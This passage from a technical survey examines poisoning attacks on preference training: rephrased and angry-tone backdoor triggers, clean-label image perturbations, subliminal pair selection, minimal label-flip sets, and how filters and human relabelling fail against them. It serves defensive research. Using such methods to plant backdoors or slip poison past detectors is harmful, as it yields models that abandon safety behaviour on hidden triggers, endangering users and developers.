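AdvBDGen comes from the research group that earlier tested label flips against DPO. The attacker wants a model that refuses harmful requests as usual but complies when the attacker rewords them in a certain way. The attacker can edit prompts and flip labels, but cannot write the answers or see the target model.

Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a language model, the generator, to reword the trigger. They trained it against two detectors, also language models, one larger than the other. The generator scored well if its version kept the original meaning and the larger detector recognised it but the smaller one did not. The larger detector stands in for the target model, which must be able to learn the trigger, and the smaller one stands in for a simple filter.

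The target models were Mistral 7B, its instruction-tuned version, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, all trained with DPO. The 75,077 training pairs came from BeaverTails, a public collection of safety-related answers. The table compares attack success rates for Mistral 7B on 512 held-out prompts.

| Poisoning rate | Fixed sentence | AdvBDGen |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 29% |
| 3% | 58% | 46% |
| 4% | 61% | 49% |
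| 5% | 63% | 57% |

In these figures, AdvBDGen needed a 4% poisoning rate to have the same effect as the fixed sentence had at 1%, although Pathmanathan and colleagues describe the two kinds of trigger as about equally effective.

The rates also start from a baseline above zero. An attack counted as successful if a clean reward model scored the answer to the reworded prompt well below the answer to the original, with the cut-off one standard deviation above the average gap for an unpoisoned model. If those gaps follow a bell curve, about 16% of an unpoisoned model's answers would also count as successes (calculated), so 29% is a modest effect.

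Because the test prompts were new, most of their triggers were also new to the model. Pathmanathan and colleagues generated 100 more rewordings for each prompt on which the backdoor worked, and 40% to 60% of these also worked. With the generator set to vary its wording the most, 99% of the rewordings were distinct and 41% to 46% still worked. Triggers made with one model also worked on others.

The reworded prompts passed both the perplexity check and the count of word sequences. Translating prompts into French, Russian or Spanish and back did not disable the backdoor. However, the changing wording gave the attacker little advantage against ordinary safety training. At a 5% poisoning rate, three passes over Anthropic's harmlessness data lowered AdvBDGen's success rate from 57% to 47% and the fixed sentence's from 64% to 44%.

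Pathmanathan and colleagues did not search the finished model for the triggers. They argue that such a search would be intractable because, unlike contestants in the 2024 trigger-finding competition, a defender would not know the trigger's position or maximum length.

### Anger as a trigger

GREAT plants a backdoor that is meant to make the model give harmful answers whenever a user asks for help with violence and sounds angry, and behave normally otherwise. The attacker acts as an annotator who adds angry sentences to violent prompts and flips the labels. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write thousands of such sentences, used a representative selection to poison the data, and held back 560 for testing.

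The researchers poisoned 1% or 10% of the harmlessness part of Anthropic's collection and used the poisoned data in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows how often six models gave harmful answers to violent requests containing angry sentences not seen in training. For comparison, it includes models poisoned with Rando and Tramèr's fixed word and models poisoned with randomly chosen angry sentences.

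| Model | Fixed word, 1% | Random anger, 1% | GREAT, 1% | Fixed word, 10% | Random anger, 10% | GREAT, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 20.0% | 41.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% | 70.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.0% | 43.8% | 56.0% | 41.5% | 63.0% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.8% | 55.3% | 61.7% | 48.0% | 56.8% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.9% | 57.1% | 68.8% | 45.8% | 57.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.7% | 60.1% | 65.7% | 53.2% | 62.6% | 82.6% |
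| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8% | 62.4% | 71.7% | 51.2% | 63.4% | 85.6% |

The fixed-word columns suggest that these models were not very safe to begin with. Anger should not trigger a backdoor tied to one rare word, yet Llama 3.1 8B still gave harmful answers to about half of the angry requests. Compared with that, GREAT added about 24 percentage points at 1% and 34 at 10% (calculated).

Dutta and colleagues also measured harm on inputs that should not activate the backdoor, but the result is inconclusive because it combines 50 violent requests without anger and 150 helpful requests into one figure. For Llama 3.1 8B at 1%, that figure was 23.7%, or about 47 harmful answers, and the violent requests could account for nearly all of them.

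The backdoor carried over to new situations. When the angry sentences concerned topics absent from training, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 71.8% of the time at the lower poisoning rate and 86.9% at the higher one. After the model had refused, angry follow-ups drew a harmful answer within three attempts 75% of the time. Fear worked about as well as anger in the two models tested. With PPO, the rates for Llama 3.2 3B were 65.5% and 75.4%, slightly lower than with DPO.

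### Defenses against GREAT

Dutta and colleagues tested six defenses on Llama 3.2 1B with 10% of the pairs poisoned.

| Defense | How it works | Harmful answers with unseen triggers |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 75.8% |
| ONION | Removes training examples with improbable words | 70.5% |
| Spectral signatures | Removes outliers among the embeddings | 72.5% |
| Activation clustering | Splits examples into two groups by the model's internal activity and removes the smaller group | 75.2% |
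| BEEAR | Retrains the finished model to resist internal changes that act like a trigger | 72.7% |
| WAG | Averages the poisoned model's weights with those of a clean model | 53.2% |
| CleanGen | Checks the model's output against a clean model as it writes | 72.3% |

The paper calls WAG only marginally effective, which may be too harsh. If the fixed-word model's 41.5% is roughly what Llama 3.2 1B would do without an anger backdoor, WAG removed about two-thirds of the backdoor's effect (calculated). But WAG needs a second model trained on clean data, and a developer who has one could use that model instead.

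In another test, GPT-5.2 looked for poison in a mix of 450 clean samples and 50 poisoned ones. It caught more poison and raised fewer false alarms as Dutta and colleagues told it more about the attack. At the most detailed level, they told it to look for angry language unrelated to the request. This clue exists partly because the researchers paired sentences and requests at random, and it would be weaker if the anger fitted the request.

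### Retraining on known triggers

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tested a defence in which the defender already knows some of AdvBDGen's triggers. The defender adds these triggers to clean prompts and retrains the model on correctly labelled pairs, which should break the link between the triggers and harmful answers. To make removal easier, the researchers kept every trigger at the start of the prompt. They also added each known trigger to its original prompt and to similar ones.

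The backdoor with changing trigger wording resisted retraining much better than the fixed-sentence one, even when the defender knew 1,000 triggers. It also persisted when the defender retrained on 80% of the clean data. Retraining did not completely remove the fixed-sentence backdoor either.

The paper puts the number of triggers used to poison the model at 1,000, but the 5% poisoning rate in these tests works out to about 3,750 pairs. The defender may therefore have known only about a quarter of the triggers, so the result does not show that retraining would fail if the defender knew all of them.

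Latent adversarial training worked much better, and the defender does not need to know any triggers. During training, an adversary disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its input, and the model learns to behave safely anyway. In the version of *AdvBDGen* published at AAAI in 2026, this sharply weakened both the fixed and the changing triggers. Sheshadri et al. also used a targeted form of the method to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*). Pathmanathan and colleagues warn that adversarial training often reduces a model's general performance, so the developer has to limit its strength.

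Dutta and colleagues did not test GREAT against latent adversarial training or retraining on known angry sentences. BEEAR, which also targets internal activity, barely affected GREAT, so the success of latent adversarial training against AdvBDGen may not carry over.

### Looking for the wrong label

The data filters in these experiments looked for the trigger, either as unusual or repeated text or as an outlier in the model's internal activity. GPT-5.2 was also asked to look for the trigger. It was told that harmful content alone was not evidence of poisoning, which is true of this dataset, but it was not asked whether the preferred answer was the worse one.

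A filter that checks for wrong labels does not need to detect the trigger. A reference reward model that prefers harmless answers will usually give a flipped pair a negative margin, whether the prompt contains a rare word, a subtle rewording or an angry outburst.

Neither paper tested such a filter on its poisoned pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues used a clean reward model only to score the trained model's answers. They call it impractical for a defense to rely on one to measure alignment, because a perfect preference model would make collecting human preferences unnecessary. But an imperfect filter can still be useful. Dutta and colleagues had clean data for WAG and CleanGen, and could also have used it to train a reference reward model.

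If a defender dropped every pair with a negative margin under a reference that is 73% accurate, as in the earlier examples, GREAT's poisoning rate would fall from 10% to 3.9%, or from 1% to 0.4% (calculated). The attack would probably still work at 3.9%, since 1% was already enough for a clear effect. The 0.4% rate is lower than any that Dutta and colleagues tested.

The real figures could differ, because the reference also takes the prompt as input, and anger or rewording might affect its scores. As with fixed triggers, the pairs that pass the filter may be weaker than average. To find out, researchers would have to filter the poisoned data and then retrain the models.

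A changing trigger also makes it harder to trust the reference, which may agree with the flipped labels if it was trained on the same kind of poison. A developer can search the reference's training data for a fixed trigger, but AdvBDGen and GREAT have no single string to search for. For GREAT, the developer could rewrite each prompt in a neutral tone and check whether the reference's preference changes. Rewriting may not work for AdvBDGen, whose triggers survived translation into another language and back.

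Counting disagreements by group could lead a developer to the trigger, as it could with rare words. At a 1% poisoning rate, GREAT adds about 425 poisoned pairs. Suppose the developer sorts prompts by subject and tone, and these pairs end up in a group of 1,000 angry, violent requests. A clean reference would disagree with about 465 labels in that group, compared with 270 if all the labels were honest, a difference of about 14 standard deviations. Honest annotators may disagree more often about violent requests, so the developer should compare the group with calm requests on the same subjects.

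AdvBDGen's prompts have no obvious tone or subject in common, but the attack works only if a model can recognise the trigger. A developer could therefore train a classifier to predict, from the prompt alone, whether the reference will disagree with the label. Difficult subjects would produce some predictable disagreement even in unpoisoned data, so people would need to review the prompts the classifier flagged. Neither paper tests this approach.

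## Poisoned pairs with correct labels

A filter that looks for wrong labels only helps if the attacker has to mislabel something. Two recent attacks on models that work with images use clean-label poison, in which the chosen output really is the better one. The attacker makes a change to an image that is too faint for people to notice but alters what a neural network learns from the pair. Fluent injected text is the nearest equivalent for language models, but a reader can see the name or opinion the attacker added.

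### How one image can pass for another

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, presented BadReward, a poisoning attack on text-to-image generators. Whenever a prompt mentions a certain subject, the poisoned generator adds something the user did not ask for, such as blood in pictures of traffic accidents or eyeglasses on old people. The first version of the paper dates from June 2025, and a revision in November 2026 moved the experiments to newer models and added tests of filters.

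An image reward model usually begins with an encoder, a network such as CLIP that turns a picture into an embedding. The model then computes a score from this embedding and the prompt, so two pictures with similar embeddings get similar scores, even if they look different to a person. Feature collision, a technique from a 2018 attack on image classifiers, exploits this. The attacker starts with a harmless picture that fits the prompt, such as an old man without glasses, and a second picture that shows the wanted feature. Software then adjusts the first picture's pixels until its embedding is close to the second's. BadReward limits the change in each colour value to 8 steps out of 255, about 3%, so the result still looks like a man without glasses.

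The attacker pairs this altered picture with a visibly worse one for the same prompt and submits both for labelling. Annotators choose the altered picture because it is better. But the reward model receives an embedding that resembles that of a man with glasses, so it learns to score glasses highly when the prompt mentions an old person.

The attacker needs a copy of the encoder's weights and a way to submit image pairs for crowdsourced labelling, but does not control the labels or the training. To attack DPO, the attacker instead needs the weights of the generator's own image encoder.

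### Success on five goals out of six

In the revised experiments, Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of the pairs and attacked two open generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained each with DPO and with a version of GRPO that takes its scores from a poisoned reward model. Three AI models voted on whether each generated picture showed the unwanted feature, and the table gives the share that did.

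| Subject and added feature | SDXL: clean | DPO | GRPO | SD 3.5: clean | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accident, blood | 3.13% | 51.56% | 60.94% | 4.69% | 40.63% | 92.58% |
| Attractive person, black skin | 2.34% | 87.50% | 52.38% | 1.56% | 87.50% | 67.58% |
| Chief executive, baldness | 4.76% | 53.91% | 62.50% | 9.38% | 92.19% | 64.84% |
| Fruit, strawberries | 9.38% | 78.91% | 85.94% | 6.25% | 96.88% | 89.84% |
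| Cat, anime style | 3.91% | 82.81% | 53.13% | 0.00% | 15.62% | 1.95% |
| Old person, eyeglasses | 26.56% | 96.88% | 84.38% | 7.81% | 92.19% | 87.50% |

The attack's highest rate was 96.88%, reached twice, both times with DPO. Blood was a hard test because clean reward models tend to give it lower scores. On a measure where 0.5 means indifference, these models started well below 0.5, and poisoning moved them above 0.80.

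The attack failed on only one goal, which was to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in anime style. The clean model drew no such cat in 256 attempts, and reinforcement learning can only reward pictures that the model sometimes produces. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor had the same problem with PPO. Duan and colleagues suggest that Flux and Z-Image, which they used to generate the poison, draw flat anime cats easily while Stable Diffusion 3.5 does not. The model can still learn the style, since an earlier attack that put anime pictures directly into supervised fine-tuning reached 63.28% on the same goal.

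Direct attacks are a useful comparison because they train the generator on pictures that visibly show the unwanted feature. With the better of its two training methods, BadReward beat the stronger of two direct attacks in 7 of 12 cases and tied in one, although its poisoned pictures did not visibly show the feature.

Ordinary use gives little sign of the attack. On prompts without the trigger subjects, standard scores for picture quality and prompt fit changed by at most 0.6%. According to the first version, synonyms also trigger the attack. Replacing the subject word with a similar one lowered the success rate by 7 to 22 percentage points, but the rate was still at least 3.8 times that of clean models. A defender who searches for a single suspicious word would therefore find only part of the trigger.

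### A clean reward model as the filter

Most of the attacks in the earlier sections were not tested against a filter that uses an unpoisoned reward model. Duan and colleagues tested such a filter by training a reward model on clean pairs and flagging pairs whose chosen image scored low or whose margin was low. They expected this to work to some extent because the poisoned embedding suggests a feature that the prompt does not mention.

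They also tried four embedding filters: two types, each applied to either the chosen image's embedding or the difference between the two images' embeddings. One type measures the Mahalanobis distance, which is an item's distance from the centre of the clean data relative to their spread in that direction. The other, an isolation forest, measures how few random cuts it takes to separate an item from the rest. The table gives the results for all six filters, with cut-offs set on held-out clean pairs.

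| Filter | AUROC | Poison caught at 1% false positives | At 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the chosen image | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Margin | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Distance, chosen image | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Isolation forest, chosen image | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Distance, difference between images | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation forest, difference between images | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |

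The margin had a slightly higher AUROC than the reward of the chosen image but caught less poison at both cut-offs. At 5% false positives, it did marginally worse than discarding pairs at random. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.670 would mean catching about 15% of the poison at that cut-off (calculated). The margin probably fell short of this because honest pairs have the most extreme margins. When an annotator's choice sharply contradicts the reward model's scores, the margin is strongly negative. A poisoned pair contains one good picture and one poor one, so its margin is probably only somewhat lower than usual. A strict cut-off therefore removes these honest pairs first. Flagging unusually high rewards as well did not help, because few poisoned pairs had them.

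Even the best filter in the table would not have protected the developer. By calculation, at a 5% false-positive rate, that filter would reduce the poisoning rate from 2% to about 1.6%, and the margin filter would leave it at 2%. In the first version's tests on an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, poisoning 1% of the pairs sometimes worked better than poisoning 2% or 3%.

The 0.808 may also overstate the filter's performance. Duan and colleagues point out that the poisoned pictures came from one generator, Flux, while the clean ones came from 18. The filter may have partly detected Flux's style instead of the attack. In that case it would also flag clean pictures from Flux, and an attacker could make it less effective by using several generators.

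The attacker tuned the poisoned pictures to look harmless to people and to mislead the encoder, not to pass the six filters. The pictures got past the reward model as a side effect. An attacker who adapted to the filters could make many altered pictures, score them with a similar reward model, and submit only those with ordinary scores and margins. Nobody has tested how much this would lower the detection rates, which are already low.

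### Why a second opinion keeps the poison

A developer who distrusts a reward model can ask people to relabel the pairs. Duan and colleagues tested this in a blind study of 120 poisoned pairs, 20 for each attack goal, with three annotators judging every pair. The majority chose the image the attacker wanted in 110 of the 120 pairs (91.67%), and individual annotators did so in 78% to 89%. When the same people looked for anomalies, the majority flagged only one altered image in the whole set.

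For comparison, the annotators also judged pairs in which one picture openly showed the unwanted feature. They chose that picture in only 70.83% of cases, so an attacker who did not hide the feature would need to control the label more often.

Relabelling can even increase the share of poison. The earlier formula for the poisoning rate after filtering assumed random flips, so a judge that agreed with a share *a* of the honest labels agreed with only 1 − *a* of the poisoned ones. If the judge agrees with a share *q* of the poisoned labels instead, a poisoning rate of *p* becomes

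$$p' = \frac{p\,q}{p\,q + (1-p)\,a}$$

With clean-label poison, *q* is about as high as *a*, or higher, so the poisoning rate stays about the same or rises. Honest datasets contain many close calls, while the attacker can make every poisoned pair an easy choice. In the first version of BadReward, the attacker did this by generating the rejected pictures at lower quality. If a new panel agreed with 91.67% of the poisoned labels and 73% of the honest ones (the agreement rate among OpenAI's text labellers), the poisoning rate would rise from 2% to 2.5% (calculated). Agreement on honest image pairs could well be higher than 73%, but relabelling would reduce the poison's share only if that agreement exceeded 91.67%.

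Clean-label poison also avoids the trade-off between strength and visibility that limits label flips, because the attacker can strengthen the effect on the encoder while keeping the label correct.

Screening the finished generator's pictures with a safety filter helps only if the filter already covers the added feature. For the blood goal, a filter called Q16 cut the share of pictures that both contained blood and reached the user from 62.11% to 3.91%, but it rejected three-quarters of all pictures. The Stable Diffusion Safety Checker lowered the share only to 58.98%. For the other five goals, which included harmless features such as strawberries and eyeglasses, neither filter lowered the success rate by more than 2.73 percentage points.

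### Teaching a model to misread what it sees

In *DPOison-VL* (October 2026), Jian and Yang attack a different kind of model, one that answers questions about images. They change only the images in the preference pairs and leave the questions, answers and labels intact. Their three goals are to make the model call a red traffic light green, call a red car blue, and mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden.

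For the traffic-light goal, every poisoned pair contains a photograph of a green light. The chosen answer says the light is green and the rejected answer says it is red, so the label is correct. Jian and Yang first tried plain feature collision, which alters the photograph until its embedding resembles that of a red light, to try to teach the model to answer "green" to red lights in general. This hardly worked, so they optimised the pixels for their effect on training instead.

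Let *T* be the model's average preference for the correct answer over the attacker's answer on photographs of red lights, measured in log-probability per token. The attacker wants *T* to fall below zero. After one training step of size η, it changes by approximately

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} \approx -\eta\,\langle g_t,\; g_c + g_p \rangle$$

where *g*_t is the gradient of *T*, *g*_c is the gradient of the DPO loss on the clean pairs and *g*_p is the gradient on the poisoned pairs. The attacker cannot influence *g*_c, but the pixels of the poisoned images affect *g*_p. The method adjusts them, within the same limit of 8 steps out of 255, until *g*_p points as nearly as possible in the direction of *g*_t. Training on green lights then pushes the model towards the wrong answer on red ones. Finally, the attacker ranks the altered pairs by how much each should lower *T* and submits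 the best.

The next table compares this method with others on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model. The numbers are attack success rates on unaltered photographs the model did not see in training.

| Method | Trump as Biden, 2% poisoned | Red car as blue, 5% | Red light as green, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs, images unaltered | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Random noise in the images | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
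| Feature collision | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Optimised images, pairs chosen at random | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| DPOison-VL in full | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Label flips | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

DPOison-VL, which keeps the labels correct, was nearly as effective as flipping them, and slightly more effective for the cars. The poisoned model still correctly answered 86% to 98% of questions about pictures the attack was not meant to affect.

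The 98% is the best case and applies to one goal on one small model. Jian and Yang used 5% poison in most other settings. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, 5% poison produced an 86% success rate for the cars. The method also worked on a less literal goal, presenting junk food as healthy. With 2% poison, it succeeded 97% of the time on the small Qwen model and 87% on the larger one, but only 48.5% on InternVL3.5-8B, another open model.

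### Filters and image processing against DPOison-VL

Jian and Yang tested three embedding filters, k-Distance, DAO and SLOF, which look for images far from their neighbours. They ran each filter with two versions of the CLIP encoder. When the filters removed 10% of the images, SLOF caught 8.5% of the poison with the smaller encoder and 12.9% with the larger one, while the other two caught less than 1%. Removing the same number of images at random would have caught 10%.

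A result that far below random suggests that the poisoned images lie unusually close together. This may be because the attacker made more than a thousand candidate pairs for each goal from only 232 to 277 photographs, so the same photograph can appear several times with different noise. Koh and colleagues clustered their poison deliberately to defeat this kind of filter, but here the clustering may be an accident of how Jian and Yang built the data. A defender could exploit it by searching for nearly identical images, though an attacker could avoid that search by using each photograph once.

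The text of the pairs could also reveal which ones are poisoned. The clean dataset had 12,283 pairs, which were either descriptions of pictures or yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. Poisoning 2% would add about 246 pairs, nearly all of them questions about the colour of a traffic light. Counting question topics would reveal them in this dataset, but might not in a larger and more varied one. Neither check has been tried.

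Randomly resizing or cropping the images before training forced the attacker to use more poison, but the attack still reached about 90% success for the Trump goal with 3% poison and for the traffic lights with 4%. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, kept the success rate low for the cars at every poisoning rate up to 8%. It did not stop the attack for the other two goals, though the traffic lights required more poison. Compressing every image takes little compute, so it may be worth doing, but an attacker who expects it could optimise the pixels to survive compression.

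Jian and Yang did not test a reward-model filter. They used one public reward model, Skywork-VL-Reward-7B, to pick the better description for some of their clean pairs, and the same model could have scored the poisoned ones. It would probably have kept them, because in each poisoned pair it would compare a true statement about a picture with a false one, and the attacker optimised the noise for a different model. This is a prediction, whereas BadReward's detection figures were measured.

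### What these attacks depend on

Both attacks need the weights of a model that reads the images. An attacker can realistically have these when the developer builds on an open encoder or starts from an open model. Keeping the weights secret protects a developer only partly. When Jian and Yang optimised images on Qwen3-VL-2B and used them to poison three other models, the pixel changes raised the success rate by 41 to 58.5 percentage points for the traffic-light goal and by 12 to 20 points for the other two goals.

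The dependence on a particular encoder could also help a defender. If a picture of a man without glasses is altered so that one encoder represents it as a man with glasses, another encoder may still represent it correctly. The first version of BadReward proposed comparing the reward with the output of an independent image model and distrusting pictures on which the two differ widely. The revised version's filter tests do not include this comparison. A correct label would not protect the poison from this filter, which checks for disagreement about what the picture shows. However, an attacker could try to mislead both encoders at once.

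It is also unclear what happens when an AI model does the labelling, which Duan and colleagues did not test. BadReward relies on annotators who see the picture as people do. An AI judge has its own encoder. If the altered pixels affect that encoder too, the judge might detect a feature that does not fit the prompt and reject the picture, and the pair would then work against the attacker. If the pixels do not affect it, the judge will label the pair much as a person would.

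There is little evidence that people overlook the changes. Duan and colleagues describe their blind study as small and its evidence as limited. For DPOison-VL, the two researchers checked the altered images with similarity measures and an AI model. Their only human evaluation, which they did themselves, was of the trained model's answers.

### Does text have a hidden channel?

These attacks are harder to replicate closely for language models because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, so a reader can see any edit to the text. The attacker can instead choose which pairs to include, without changing any of the words.

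Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that this can be enough. Their method, logit-linear selection, starts from a system prompt *s* that describes the wanted behaviour, for example an instruction to answer in Spanish. For each pair in an ordinary dataset, it measures how much the prompt raises the probability of the chosen answer compared with the rejected one:

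$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(y_c \mid s, x)}{P(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(y_r \mid s, x)}{P(y_r \mid x)}$$

The selection method then keeps the highest-scoring pairs. Most of them have no visible connection with the behaviour, and each favours it only slightly, but these effects add up over many pairs. A model trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish although the dataset contained no Spanish. Other selections gave models a particular taste or persona. According to *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the same selection works on models with different architectures.

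Every selected pair is real and keeps its original label, so a margin filter, a second annotator or a reader would find no more wrong with it than with any other honest pair. In this respect, the method is even harder to catch than BadReward, because nobody has altered the data.

The method requires much more control over the dataset, however. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used it to pick 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, and training on them made every model tested more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the target. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) selected from the top 5% of the positive-scoring pairs, in a large collection, to all of them, in a small one. Both papers trained models only on the selected pairs. When an attacker contributes 2% of the data, the 98% of ordinary pairs work against such weak effects, and these experiments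 do not show whether any effect would remain. The method suits an attacker who publishes a "curated" subset of a well-known dataset.

Selection may also be limited in what it can plant in a model. According to lecture notes from MIT, subliminal effects are best understood as amplifying tendencies the model already had rather than teaching it something new.

One promising tool for defenders is SALVE, which *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduces to put such effects into words. SALVE detected the hidden traits in the selected pairs. It examines what a whole dataset does to a model, so it does not depend on any single pair looking suspicious. A defender who already suspects a particular behaviour could compute Δ for it and check whether the dataset's average is much higher than that of comparable data.

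The labels themselves can also carry a faint signal. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B write five continuations for each of many lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, instructed to love a certain animal, acted as the judge. The continuations were ranked by how much this instruction raised their probability, with the top one labeled chosen and the bottom one rejected. DPO on these pairs raised the first model's preference for cats by 5.5 points compared with a control, and training on the reversed labels lowered it by 7.9. The effect varied by animal and was weakest for pandas. No list of numbers is better than another, so none of the labels is wrong, and a second judge would have no grounds for correcting them.

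## How many flips an attack needs, and training that tolerates them

A filter does not have to remove every poisoned pair if the ones it misses are too few to change the model. The number it can miss depends on what the attacker wants, and theory can give that number exactly for simplified models. A developer can also change the training so that the same number of wrong labels does less damage.

### Why every flip has a fixed effect

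*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyses DPO on a log-linear model, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to e^(ψ·θ). The features ψ(*x*, *y*) are a fixed list of numbers for each answer, and training adjusts only their weights θ, much like training only the last layer of a network.

Let *v* be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. The implicit margin is then *d* = β *v*·(θ − θ_ref), where θ_ref holds the starting weights. A flip reverses the sign of both *v* and *d*, so the gradients of the pair's loss before and after it are

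$$\nabla\ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-d)\,v, \qquad \nabla\ell_{\text{flip}} = \beta\,\sigma(d)\,v$$

and the difference between them is

$$\nabla\ell_{\text{flip}} - \nabla\ell = \beta\,\big[\sigma(d)+\sigma(-d)\big]\,v = \beta v$$

The two sigmoid terms add up to one whatever the value of *d*. The weights θ affect the gradients only through *d*, so the flip shifts the gradient by β*v* at every stage of training.

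An attacker can therefore compute the effect of each flip before training starts, and the effects of several flips simply add up. Suppose the attacker wants the model to end up with weights θ†. The honest labels pull the model away from that point with a total gradient *g*†. Training settles there if the flipped set *F* cancels the pull:

$$\sum_{i\in F}\beta v_i = -g^\dagger$$

The attacker now has to pick as few vectors as possible from a fixed list so that they add up to a given sum. Finding the best selection is NP-hard in general, but an approximate solution is enough. The loss here includes a penalty for drifting from the starting weights, which gives it a single minimum. If the flips leave a gradient of length δ at the target, the trained weights end up within δ/*m* of the target, where *m* measures how sharply the loss curves.

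The paper tested two search methods on 50 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), and both recovered a planted set of 7 flips. The policy retrained on the flipped data was 0.224 from the clean policy, about 19 times its distance from the target. The researchers had built the target from those 7 flips, so a solution was guaranteed to exist. The flips were also 14% of the pairs, and the test gives little indication of how many flips an attack on a real dataset would need.

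In a full language model the sigmoid terms still add up to one, but *v* becomes a difference between two gradients that changes as the model learns. The equation then applies only near the target, and training may converge elsewhere.

### Budgets that are too small

The features in this analysis have a length of at most 1, so *v* has a length of at most 2 and one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. An attack with *K* flips must fail if the pull of the honest labels, less the tolerated error δ, exceeds 2β*K*. Two sharper conditions also rule out every possible choice of *K* flips:

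$$\|g^\dagger\|-\delta > \sqrt{K}\,\|V\|_2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \big(\|g^\dagger\|-\delta\big)^2 > B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big)$$

The columns of the matrix *V* are the shifts β*v*, and ‖*V*‖₂ measures how strongly they can reinforce each other in a single direction. *B* is the length of the longest shift. The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two shifts, so it is 0 if they are all at right angles to each other and 1 if two of them lie along the same line.

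The second condition shows why similar pairs help an attacker. Under its formula, 100 flips of length 1 can cancel a pull of at most 10 when the coherence μ is 0, and 100 when μ is 1. A random sample of 401 SHP pairs had a μ of 0.807 and a sample chosen for variety had 0.263, which give calculated limits of about 90 and 52. But μ depends on the two most similar pairs in the dataset, so a single near-duplicate pushes it towards 1, and the condition then gives no tighter limit than counting flips. This is another reason to remove near-duplicates. They probably also made it possible to promote a harmful answer with only 90 flips.

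A developer would find these conditions hard to use, because computing *g*† requires clean labels and each calculation covers only one target. Ruling out harmful behaviour in general would mean checking many targets.

β scales both the effect of each flip and the honest gradients in *g*†, so it cancels apart from the drift penalty. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect protection from a small β, although the simplest condition also appears to favour one because each flip then has a weaker effect. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a smaller β strengthened their backdoor.

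### The same attack with fewer flips

Published attacks may use more flips than they need. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* takes the flips from an existing attack and looks for a smaller set that trains the same reward model.

The method starts from a reward model with fixed features and a trainable linear layer. Let *w*ᵢ be 1 if the first answer in pair *i* wins and 0 if the second does, and let φᵢ be the difference between the two answers' features. Training reaches its minimum when

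$$\sum_i \sigma(r\cdot\varphi_i)\,\varphi_i = \sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i$$

where *r* holds the weights of the linear layer. The labels enter only through the sum on the right, so two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model. The sum has one component per feature, perhaps a few thousand, while the dataset may have a hundred thousand labels. That leaves the attacker a lot of freedom. Starting from the honest labels *w* and the labels *w*^A of the existing attack, the attacker solves

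$$\min_{w'}\sum_i |w'_i-w_i| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w'_i\varphi_i=\sum_i w^A_i\varphi_i,\quad 0\le w'_i\le 1$$

and rounds the result to whole labels. A standard linear-programming solver can do this. The paper also derives a lower limit on the cost of reaching a given reward model, which depends only on the part of the label changes that the features can register. Adding features to a model can raise the minimum cost but never lower it.

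The researchers tested the method on RankPoison, the attack that lengthens answers, with 5% of the labels flipped. They trained three whole language models with DPO, although the theory assumes fixed features. The table shows how many flips the method saved and how much longer the answers were than those from a model trained on the original labels.

| Dataset and model | Flips saved | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, fewer flips |
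|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| Anthropic's collection, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| Anthropic's collection, Llama 2 7B | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| Anthropic's collection, Llama 2 13B | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

The savings follow the theory. They are larger on Anthropic's 160,800 pairs than on PKU-SafeRLHF's 73,907, and smallest for Llama 2 13B, which has the most features. The method saved nothing on a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than the models had features. On Anthropic's pairs, however, the attack also became weaker, losing half its effect for Phi-3.5-mini. The main results compare the reduced attack only with the full 5% version. Running RankPoison itself at 3.5% would show how much the optimisation contributed.

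### Why some attacks need a share of the data and others a fixed number

Under the bounds above, the number of flips an attack needs grows with the size of the dataset. Suppose the honest pairs pull against the target with an average gradient of length 0.1β. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, their total pull is 10,000β, and an attacker needs at least 5,000 flips to cancel it. Doubling the dataset doubles both the total pull and the minimum number of flips, so the attacker must still flip at least 5% of the pairs (calculated).

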